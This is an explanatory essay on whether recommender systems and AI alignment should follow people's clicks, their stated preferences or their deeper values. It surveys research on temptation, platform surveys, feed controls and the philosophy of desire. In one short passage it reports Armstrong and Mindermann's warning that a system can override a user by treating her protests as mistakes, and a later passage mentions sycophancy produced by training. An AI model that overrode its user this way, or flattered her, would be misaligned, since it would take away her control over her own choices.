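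Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values. The woman may love clips and choose well, or she may love lessons and choose badly. Even the absurd explanation that she hates clips and always chooses what she hates most predicts every click correctly.

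More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Turning "she loves clips and picks the best option" into "she hates clips and picks the worst" requires only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. A believable account is longer, since it has to specify each bias, how strong it is and when it operates. They argue, less formally, that a preference for simplicity would therefore favour useless explanations, such as that she values doing exactly what she does.

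Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. Two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him with a big win, because his confidence has convinced her that his hand is stronger.

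An observer could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret such evidence are already making many assumptions about her. The observer could also examine how she reached the decision, which Gul and Pesendorfer wanted economists to do without. If she had calculated the odds from the cards, she was probably playing for money. But the observer would still have to know what each step in her thinking meant.

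People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. These are *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Anwar and colleagues make one when they assume that ratings reflect enrichment better than choices do.

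*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a related result for people who discount the future hyperbolically. Their behaviour generally reveals too little about their preferences for an observer to work out which course of action would be best for them.

These proofs apply to an observer who relies on behaviour alone, but one who also makes sensible assumptions can learn a great deal. A company has to make assumptions however many clicks it collects. The same is true if it runs a survey, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the company has to assume something about how honest people are and how well they know themselves.

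### Inferring values by modelling the bias

Evans and colleagues put such assumptions into an algorithm. In their test, characters walk around a small map to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Each place gives some utility on arrival and some a moment later, so a doughnut can be tempting without being the better meal.

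The algorithm starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, rate of discounting and tendency to make random mistakes. Some are naive, some are sophisticated and some don't discount at all. For each one, it calculates how likely that person is to take the observed route. If Alice is naive, the algorithm infers that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

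In another test, one character went to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. An algorithm that assumed no bias inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as a random mistake. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, because the detour is hard to explain except as a way to avoid temptation. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the character preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices when they judge what someone wants.

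People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested Alice liked the cafe, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. Other participants, who saw no earlier trips and were not told what Alice knew, more often suggested that she had not known about a nearer doughnut shop or that she liked the farther one better.

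Evans and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is a limited standard, because the judges could be wrong. The characters were also drawings, with no real preferences to check the answers against. The detour was the best evidence of what the character wanted, but a real app seldom records its users' detours. If a woman leaves her phone in the kitchen to avoid the app, the company learns only that she didn't open it.

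### Steering the feed by refusing

If a company cannot reliably infer what a user values, she might try to teach its algorithm by refusing what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this is worthwhile for her. For example, a user might open a music app at work to hear calm music, but also be a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to accept what the app offers, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens.

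The singer's songs keep everyone listening longer, so an app that maximises listening time will favour them. If this user listens to them for twice as long as she listens to calm music, she has to refuse more than half of them before calm music produces more listening time. She loses some enjoyment with each refusal, because she likes the singer.

The hardest case for her is when so many other users want the singer that their behaviour determines what the app offers by default. Let r(b) be the reward she gets from calm music and r(a) the smaller reward she gets from the singer. Shirali proves that refusing then pays only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is greater than

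r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Suppose calm music is worth 6 to her, the singer is worth 5.4, and one refusal is enough to show the app what she wants. She loses 5.4 by refusing, and each later recommendation is worth 0.6 more to her. She needs nine of those to make up the loss, so she has to look ten recommendations ahead, counting the one she refused. If the singer were worth only 4 to her, she would have to look three ahead. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts whatever the app offers, so the app in effect trains her to suit its own objective.

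A signal that takes a little effort to send can make steering easier. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes her 0.3 units of effort. She can press it and still listen to about half of the singer's songs in the meantime, so she gives up less to show what she wants. With the other numbers unchanged, she has to look only six recommendations ahead instead of ten. The "not interested" button on X is an example.

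Shirali's result is also theoretical. It assumes that the user knows how much she will enjoy each kind of item and that the algorithm interprets her refusals correctly. Shirali cites earlier empirical work in which users did behave strategically, by acting in ways that set them apart from people with other tastes. But in the model, the reflective self alone decides whether to start an item. Users with strong present bias may lack self-control at that step too, and they are the least likely to give up a song now for better ones later. They have the most need to steer their feeds but may be the least able to do so.

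### Whose judgement counts

All of this work distinguishes what a person does from what she really wants, and critics can object that the distinction is a value judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but their mathematics doesn't require this. Someone else could argue that the impulsive self's preferences are the real ones and that the reflective self merely disapproves of them.

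The answer matters because the woman's judgement of the same evening depends on when she makes it. The day before, the evening is worth −1.2 to her, and on the night it is worth 0.8. The next morning, when the pleasure is over and she is tired, it may feel like −7. A survey at breakfast would therefore record her lowest valuation. If she weighed all days equally, the evening would be worth 5 − 7 = −2.

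There is a good case for weighing all days equally, since this favours no moment over another and leads to the choice she would endorse on any day before the evening itself. But it is still a principle about how to live, and she could reject it. Her plans may also be mistaken, because people sometimes make plans out of shame or misplaced ambition. A woman who plans a lesson for every evening of the week may be better off not sticking to it.

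Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender imposes no outside values. They compare it to *libertarian paternalism*, the idea that institutions may guide people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In their view, a company is only deciding which of the user's selves to serve. They suggest letting new users choose between their system and an engagement-based one. They expect users to choose theirs, because it would better serve the self that is choosing. That may be true when someone first signs up, but if the app offered her the same choice at half past ten, in the middle of a clip, she might well choose the engagement-based system.

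The objection applies equally to engagement-based ranking, because giving priority to whatever the user wants while she is holding the phone is also a judgement about which of her preferences should count.

Correcting for people's mistakes also has risks. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system is designed to satisfy a person's values and models her as partly irrational, it can score better by making decisions for her. If the model has her values wrong, the system may treat her protests as further mistakes. A company that corrects for temptation therefore needs to give users a way to overrule its account of what they want.

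## The view that systems should ask people what they want

If a company cannot tell from its log whether the woman's evening was good for her, it could ask her. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued for this in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, when most designers had turned from ratings to logs. They accept that behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour very well, and they cite Amatriain's remark, based on experience at Netflix, that it works better than explicit ratings "almost always". But their focus is the exceptions, such as people who want to eat better, change their taste in music or see fewer posts that they read only because they hate them.

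Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when people say one thing and do another. People may not understand what they really want, in which case a company would do well to follow their behaviour instead of their words. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will strengthen habits they want to change.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the problem is timing, because an algorithm observes what people prefer when they choose and misses what they preferred beforehand or will prefer afterwards. It therefore learns their "wants", which are immediately rewarding, better than their "shoulds", which benefit them over the long term. Someone might value learning about the climate but feel that sports news is all she can manage after work. A company can ask her at a calmer moment what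 she would like to see, and her answer should be closer to what she prefers on reflection than her clicks are.

Morewedge and colleagues still warn against replacing behaviour with stated preferences altogether. People often know that they prefer one thing to another but not why, so their explanations may be wrong. The researchers recommend collecting both kinds of evidence and examining where they differ.

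In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) widen the question to values, which they define as what people "consider important in life". They point out that a ranking system needs a target. A rule against false news, for example, doesn't determine which of ten thousand true stories to show. Somebody has to decide what counts as good, and Stray and colleagues want designers to consult the people the system affects, including people who don't use it.

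### Asking about single items

The most direct method is the *item survey*, a short question about one post or video. Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was worth the user's time, and YouTube has asked what viewers thought of a video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the best public account of the practice. It came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

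Platforms usually show these questions for a small random sample of items. Random sampling helps because it also reaches people who scroll without reacting, whereas most likes and comments come from a few very active people. But the answers are sparse. If a user sees 300 posts a day, the platform asks about one post in a thousand, and she answers one question in ten, the platform gets about one answer a month from her.

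Platforms fill the gap with a model that predicts how each user would answer about each item. They train it on the answers they have, just as they train a model to predict likes, and add its prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. The table extends the invented example of the three videos, starting from their scores when a reply has a weight of 5.

| Video | Engagement score | P(she says it was worth her time) | Total if the survey term weighs 1 |
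|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle lesson | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| Friend's holiday video | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Car-park argument | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The lesson overtakes the argument once the survey term weighs more than 0.5.

Real predictions are much less accurate than this. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. Suppose half of all posts are worth people's time, and a model sorts them into a higher-ranked half and a lower-ranked half. At a correlation of 0.2, 60 per cent of the higher-ranked posts would be worth people's time, compared with 40 per cent of the lower-ranked ones. Such predictions are useful to a company that ranks billions of posts, but they are a poor guide to what one person would say about one video. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject or by user.

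The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants had often found that answers change a lot depending on whether the question is about a user's own anger at a post or the anger it might cause in others. Many people also choose 4 or 5 on any five-point scale. This may be why YouTube once offered five options, four of them favourable, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also search for an innocuous question and use the answers to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

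### What platforms have disclosed about surveys

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item surveys. Cunningham and colleagues also collected public statements. In 2019, YouTube researchers described a system that predicts survey answers and ranks videos by the predicted answers, and in 2021 the company said it predicted answers for all its users. Facebook said in 2021 that it predicted which posts people would find worth their time or inspirational. Instagram predicts whether people will call a short video entertaining or funny, and in 2023 it acknowledged that it is hard to extrapolate from the few who answer.

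According to leaked documents, Facebook ran a 15-day test in 2020 that added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't establish that people were happier with their feeds.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though other surveys were not. If that holds up, a company could ask users what they value without losing them. But Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for the link, and much of the evidence at the workshop was unpublished testimony from people who work on these systems.

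Asking people about the whole service has been less useful for ranking than asking about single items. Most changes to a feed alter overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect. In a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to a formula meant to favour "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5 per cent.

### Buttons and settings

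Explicit controls let users state a preference without being asked. They can press "show me less", mute a word, block an account or switch to a chronological feed. Some of these controls remove items, while others, such as X's "not interested" button, provide data for a prediction.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a single-digit percentage of their users use any control other than following accounts. One platform had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

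Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are content with the default. In a lawsuit against Meta, Massachusetts quoted an internal document from 2021 about a setting that hides like counts on posts. When users had to switch it on, 0.72 per cent did so. When it was on from the start, 35 per cent left it on. The two figures cannot both be the share of people who want like counts hidden, and probably neither is. Many people seem to keep whatever setting they are given, so keeping a default can't count as a stated preference.

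Rare signals can still be valuable. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Yet when it ranked posts using a model trained to predict dislikes from signals such as the small "X" on each post, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. However, people can abuse a button that strongly affects ranking. Some users report posts to hurt an opponent, so some platforms cap the effect of these signals or give less weight to users they don't trust.

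People are also poor judges of whether a control works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could make users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice large effects from working controls. A company therefore can't test a control just by asking people whether they like having it.

### Value inferred from one trusted button

If people seldom press a button but mean it when they do, a company might use those presses to interpret their other behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter notifications that recommend tweets. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, and used the "See less often" button as their *anchor variable*, the one behaviour whose relation to value they took as known. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification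 they value.

Suppose, for example, that people press the button on 4 per cent of the notifications they click on but don't value, and on 1 per cent of all the notifications they click on. Then a quarter of the notifications they click on must be unwanted, because 1 is a quarter of 4. A click therefore indicates a 75 per cent chance that the person valued the notification. The company can repeat the calculation for other behaviour and rank notifications by the results, without asking anyone a new question.

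The 4 per cent is hard to find because nobody can observe which clicks were on unwanted notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt used notifications that Twitter had sent at random to estimate how often people click on things they don't value, assuming that people valued none of those notifications. They also assumed that people valued half of the notifications the algorithm had chosen.

They fitted the model to three days of interactions by millions of users. From a starting probability of 0.5, a click raised the estimated chance of value to 0.65, watching a video raised it to 0.77 and a reply raised it to 0.93. The estimate also depended on how behaviors combined. If someone opened Twitter from a notification on her phone's home screen and stayed a long time, the estimate was 0.91, but if she was already in the app when she clicked, the estimate after a long stay was only 0.64.

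An earlier version of the model had scored a click at only 0.32, which would make it a sign that the person did *not* value the notification. This happened because people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". The results became plausible once the researchers allowed for this.

However, Milli and colleagues tested the method mainly by checking that the behaviours came out in a plausible order, and left a comparison with users' survey answers as a further test. The figure for replies is a reason to make that comparison because, as they acknowledge, people may reply out of anger, as with the ragebait that Bier later described on X. If an angry user replies but doesn't press "See less often", the method counts her reply as a sign of value. It covers every user and requires no extra effort from them, but it can detect only the kinds of dissatisfaction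 that lead people to press the button.

### Feeds that take instructions

A "show me less" button doesn't let the woman specify what she wants less of. She may object to arguments, strangers, car parks or being shown anything after ten o'clock. She could explain which in ordinary language, and a language model could then compare each candidate item with her instruction and raise or lower its score, or reorder the finished feed.

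Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, propose an interface of this kind. They prefer it to a fixed set of sliders because whoever designs the sliders decides which values people can ask for. An instruction can also describe a whole feed. One participant in their study put a Fox News story beside a CNN story so that the reader would get more than one side. Questions about single posts would not have captured that wish.

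Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had a similar idea but saw two obstacles. People who rarely press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence, and the system needs to know enough about each post to apply the instruction. Kim and colleagues add that some people can't easily say what they want, and suggest changing the feed as users type so they can see the result and correct it.

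Some instructions also raise an ethical problem. Stray and colleagues imagine a user who asks for dieting videos on a platform that can infer she has an eating disorder. They ask whether the company may, or even must, go against her stated wish if research shows that such videos harm people like her.

### What young adults put in a feed

Kim and colleagues also studied what people do when they have time to arrange a feed. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed.

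People gave most of their coins to sources rated reliable by NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets, but they reacted to unreliable sources about as often as to reliable ones. The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they reacted to a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. This criterion is easy to meet, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins.

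Twenty people who showed a gap were then interviewed for an hour. Each chose one of three imaginary users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. They explained their choices aloud, then compared their feed with the same posts ranked by total engagement. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most participants preferred their own version. On average, their rankings resembled the engagement ranking less than random rankings did.

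Four of the twenty produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they thought the task was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. The second pair are a problem for any system that relies on stated wishes, because they couldn't recognise what they wanted.

The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. The main result is also less surprising because everyone interviewed had already given few coins to some kind of low-quality content. The curated feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which is mildly reassuring about information cocoons. But the researchers had built political variety into the 15 posts, and participants were choosing for somebody else.

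### Recommending what people ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which tested recommendations on the people who received them. First, 898 people rated 52 posts of news articles on how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42, such as whether she was inclined to read an article now or save it for later.

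They then recruited 6,488 new people, who responded to the 42 posts and were recommended one of the remaining ten. Depending on the group, the recommendation was based on the person's predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom actual and ideal preferences led to different recommendations. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be personal finance tips, for example, while those based on actual preferences were more likely to be about a paternity scandal.

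| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations also said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service and thought better of the company's motives. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than a random article on every measure.

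The experiment shows that a company can predict people's ideals from their responses to other items, without asking each new user about them. It is weaker evidence that users would be better off. The "actual" preferences were also survey ratings, so the experiment compared answers to two questions rather than comparing answers with clicks. It also covered only one article per person, nobody paid, and it did not track whether anyone came back. Someone who has just read about pensions may say she is better off because articles about pensions are meant to make readers better off. An audit of Twitter that re-ranked the posts in people's own timelines by what they said they wanted is closer to ordinary use.

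### Aspiration and the unwatched film

Critics of surveys say that people answer as they would like to appear. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by having participants choose for an imaginary user, and platforms do something similar when they ask whether a post would make other people angry. But answers to indirect questions can fail to reflect what respondents want for themselves. A participant who builds a balanced feed for a young conservative may think young conservatives ought to read one, without wanting one herself.

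People also give up nothing when they make hypothetical choices, as defenders of behavioural data point out. Giving them a fixed budget of coins to divide helps a little, because a coin spent on science can't be spent on gossip, but they still give up no time. The objection is weaker for questions asked afterwards. When an app asks whether a video was worth twenty minutes, the viewer has already given up the time and is judging something that happened to her.

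The best-known evidence of the gap comes from a study of online DVD rentals by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009). According to Anwar and colleagues, the study used records from a service called Quickflix to compare the order in which customers rented films with the order in which they returned them. A customer who rents a serious drama and then a comedy, but returns the comedy first, has presumably put off watching the drama. Morewedge and colleagues cite the same study but describe the customers as Netflix users. They report that people fill their lists with highbrow films and end up watching lowbrow ones.

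A company that recommended only from such lists would fill its customers' shelves with films they don't watch. This is a good objection to using stated preferences alone, and the temptation model described above was built to handle it. But it doesn't show that the lists were insincere. The order in which customers returned films reflects what they felt like watching on the night, and the dispute is over whether that is a better guide than the list. Some customers may also have been saving a long film for a free weekend.

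Checking whether the list was right would require knowing how people felt after watching the film they kept putting off. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment comes close, because everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it. When given a choice, 60 per cent of the people offered their ideal article turned it down. After reading it, people in that group reported less enjoyment than those who read what they actually wanted, but felt better off. The researchers found no sign that this depended on whether people had chosen to read the article.

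## The view that values are more than preferences

Suppose two women watch clips until half past eleven every night, and both say in a survey that they enjoy them. One is content to spend her evenings this way. The other enjoys the clips just as much but wishes she didn't feel drawn to them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this difference matters most, but neither the women's viewing logs nor their survey answers would show it.

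The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the point in 1971 with the example of drug addicts. His *unwilling addict* craves the drug but sides with his wish to abstain. As Rostbøll explains, he wants the drug but does not want to want it. The *willing addict* has the same craving and is glad to have it. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever it took to get the craving back if he lost it. Both men take the drug, but they differ in their *second-order volitions*, Frankfurt's term for a person's wishes about which of her desires should move her to act. He also described a *wanton*, who has no such wishes and, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, does not care about his will.

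Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though the addiction would have made him take it anyway. By the same reasoning, a viewer who is content to spend her evening on video clips watches them of her own free will, even if she would find it hard to stop. A company that accepted this would ask users whether they want to want the clips. It would leave contented viewers alone and offer reluctant ones a way to stop.

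The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. The reluctant viewer might disown her desire to watch the clips because her colleagues sneer at them, and on a better day she might disown the snobbery instead. Watson thought that a person's values, her judgements of what is worth doing, have an authority that her desires lack.

### What a better-informed person would want

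Another way to deal with doubtful desires is to correct for ignorance and poor reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which may rest on mistakes, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton changed the question from what a fully informed version of a person would want for herself to what that version would want the actual person to want. The answers can differ because knowledge alters tastes. A version of the woman who knew everything about bicycles would find the chain lesson too elementary to watch, but she might still advise the actual woman to watch it.

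In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI acting for everyone should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. An app that applied the idea to one user would predict what she would want under those conditions and act on that prediction now.

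Nobody can observe what the woman would have concluded from thinking she never did, so a developer would have to model how she reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of *resource rationality*, which treat many apparent mistakes as sensible ways to save time and attention. Such a model gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, so a time limit that the woman set on a quiet Sunday would count for more than a swipe at eleven at night. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between certain explanations of it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming resource rationality might help.

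People who hold this view still regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. Some changes in what a person wants, such as those caused by an addictive environment, do not make her better informed, so more information would not show which of her preferences to serve. It is also unclear what being fully informed involves. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory built on preferences cannot answer this without a view of what matters that comes from elsewhere. If a woman watching clips in the evening must vividly imagine tomorrow's tiredness to count as informed, she probably stops at ten. But a vivid idea of how funny the next clip will be is also information, and it could keep her watching.

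### Six things a system could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets for aligning AI, though people often speak of "what users want" as a single target. The right-hand column applies the six to the woman who has told her app that she would like fewer clips.

| Target | What the system does | What the app might do tonight |
|---|---|---|
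| Instructions | What she literally asks | Join ten clips into one long video, so that there are fewer |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by it | Cut the total time she spends on clips |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Keep the clips coming |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stop after the forty minutes she would settle on |
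| Interests | What is good for her, whether or not she wants it | Stop early enough for her to sleep |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Also drop the car-park clip, because nobody asked the strangers in it |

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, which shows the problem with following instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several problems with revealed preferences, including that they can be *adaptive*, meaning that people have adjusted them to what they can get. A woman who cannot afford evenings out may come to prefer video clips, and an app that serves this preference does nothing about her lack of money.

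The last two rows require someone to say what is good for the woman and what is morally right. Gabriel argues that no amount of data on what people do can settle these questions, because the people could be mistaken. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than for developers to choose a true morality and build it in.

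### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are fundamental. They call the usual approach to alignment *preferentist* and reject its assumptions one by one.

It first assumes that people act to satisfy preferences and that a utility function, which gives every option a number, can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference is a *thin* concept, which records only that one option ranks above another. Health, honesty and beauty are *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. The difference matters when a system has to predict whether someone will like something new. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the woman prefers the bicycle lesson out of thrift, in which case she may like a video on darning socks, or because she loves machines, in which case she may like one on clocks.

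Some options may also have no ranking. She may be unable to say whether an evening with her mother is better than an evening to herself, and adding five pounds to one option would not settle it. If the two were exactly equal to her, the five pounds would decide it. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person first judges the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then acts.

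Another preferentist assumption is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which requires it to be able to rank everything. The classic argument is that anyone who can't do so can be exploited. Suppose the woman holds a concert ticket and £5, and can't rank concerts against dinners. She swaps the ticket and the money for a dinner voucher, then swaps the voucher for the concert ticket alone, and has lost £5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen for a reply. The woman can avoid the loss, without ranking concerts against dinners, if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory sets no standard for which preferences are worth having. Someone who always preferred clips to sleep would satisfy it.

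Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the assumption that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences. Preferences depend on context and conflict over time, so they often don't determine what a system should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who compare pairs of answers to train chatbots usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would want for themselves. These judgements apply a standard, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think is the proper target for alignment.

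The remaining assumption is that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together. Its main support is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's preferences and the system's all obey the axioms of expected utility, the people share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the system's utility for any outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs:

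U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't apply to people whose preferences are incomplete. Summing preferences can also be the wrong way to decide. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders should perhaps have a veto. They also suggest that decisions about harm should give more weight to the people most exposed to it.

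They propose replacing preferences with *role-based norms*, standards that suit the job a system does. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and others would use them to judge the system's conduct. A good general assistant, for example, would admit that it was unsure what the woman wanted. It would respect her values as well as her immediate requests and help her choose without manipulating her. If she could not rank watching clips against sleeping, it would not pretend to know which was better.

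The role of a video app is less clear. It could be like a good librarian, who would find her the bicycle lesson, or a good entertainer, who would keep her laughing until half past eleven. Someone has to decide which of these the app should resemble before we can use its role to work out what it should show her that evening.

### What the newer proposals would measure

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment to find out what their authors meant by values. They report that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. But they started from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences was likely. Their annotators agreed on about 86 per cent of papers when judging whether values meant preferences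 or principles, but on only 53 per cent when judging whether an account of values was thin or thick. The finding that 3 per cent of papers gave a thick account is therefore not very reliable.

Smart and colleagues want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology, which studies values as people practise them in a particular place and culture, but they don't offer a procedure for doing so. An anthropologist who spent time with the woman might learn that she sends the best clips to her sister and that the two discuss them on Sundays. This would show a meaning in her evenings that is missing from both her log and her remark at breakfast.

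Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value but leave open which values people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they say. A plain list of principles lacks such a structure. For example, if a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the chatbot should give them.

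Their main example is *moral graph elicitation*, a method from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone may begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". The interviewer then asks what he would pay attention to in choosing a good reply, and he may mention whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records this as a value if he cares about it as more than a means to something else.

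Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would be growing wiser. These judgements form the links of a graph, and an algorithm uses them to identify the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is impressive for such a subject, although it doesn't show that the resulting advice would help the girl. Edelman and Lowe helped to devise the method and are also among those who report its success in *Full-Stack Alignment*.

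An AI agent might ask the woman what she notices when an evening goes well. She might say that she laughs, that the time feels like her own and that she wakes up rested. The agent could then look for evenings with all three. Edelman and colleagues also imagine an intermediary that negotiates for thousands of users and pays companies according to how well those users' lives go by their own values, so the app would earn more if the woman slept. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

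In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every chatbot provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The usual training rewards answers that please users immediately, which encourages sycophancy. One of their examples is a person who enjoys scrolling and eating snacks while knowing that neither is good for her in the long run.

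Under this proposal, the provider would contact consenting users days or weeks later to ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Studies could add established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Users would also choose the chatbot's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user. If the woman asked a coach for more clips at half past ten, it might mention that she had wanted to be asleep by eleven, and then find the clips if she insisted.

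### The missing inner agent

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the assumption, made in most attempts to look beneath a person's choices, that there is something definite to find. They argue that economists who correct for people's errors picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent's consistent preferences should appear once the economist removes the faults. Infante and his coauthors find no evidence in psychology that such an agent exists.

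In one example, cafeteria customers take more cake if it stands at the front of the counter. To say that the display misleads a customer, an economist has to suppose that she has a true preference between cake and fruit that doesn't depend on the display. But she knows what both are and has made no mistake in reasoning. She feels more like cake when she sees it first, and somebody with perfect knowledge, memory and willpower might feel the same.

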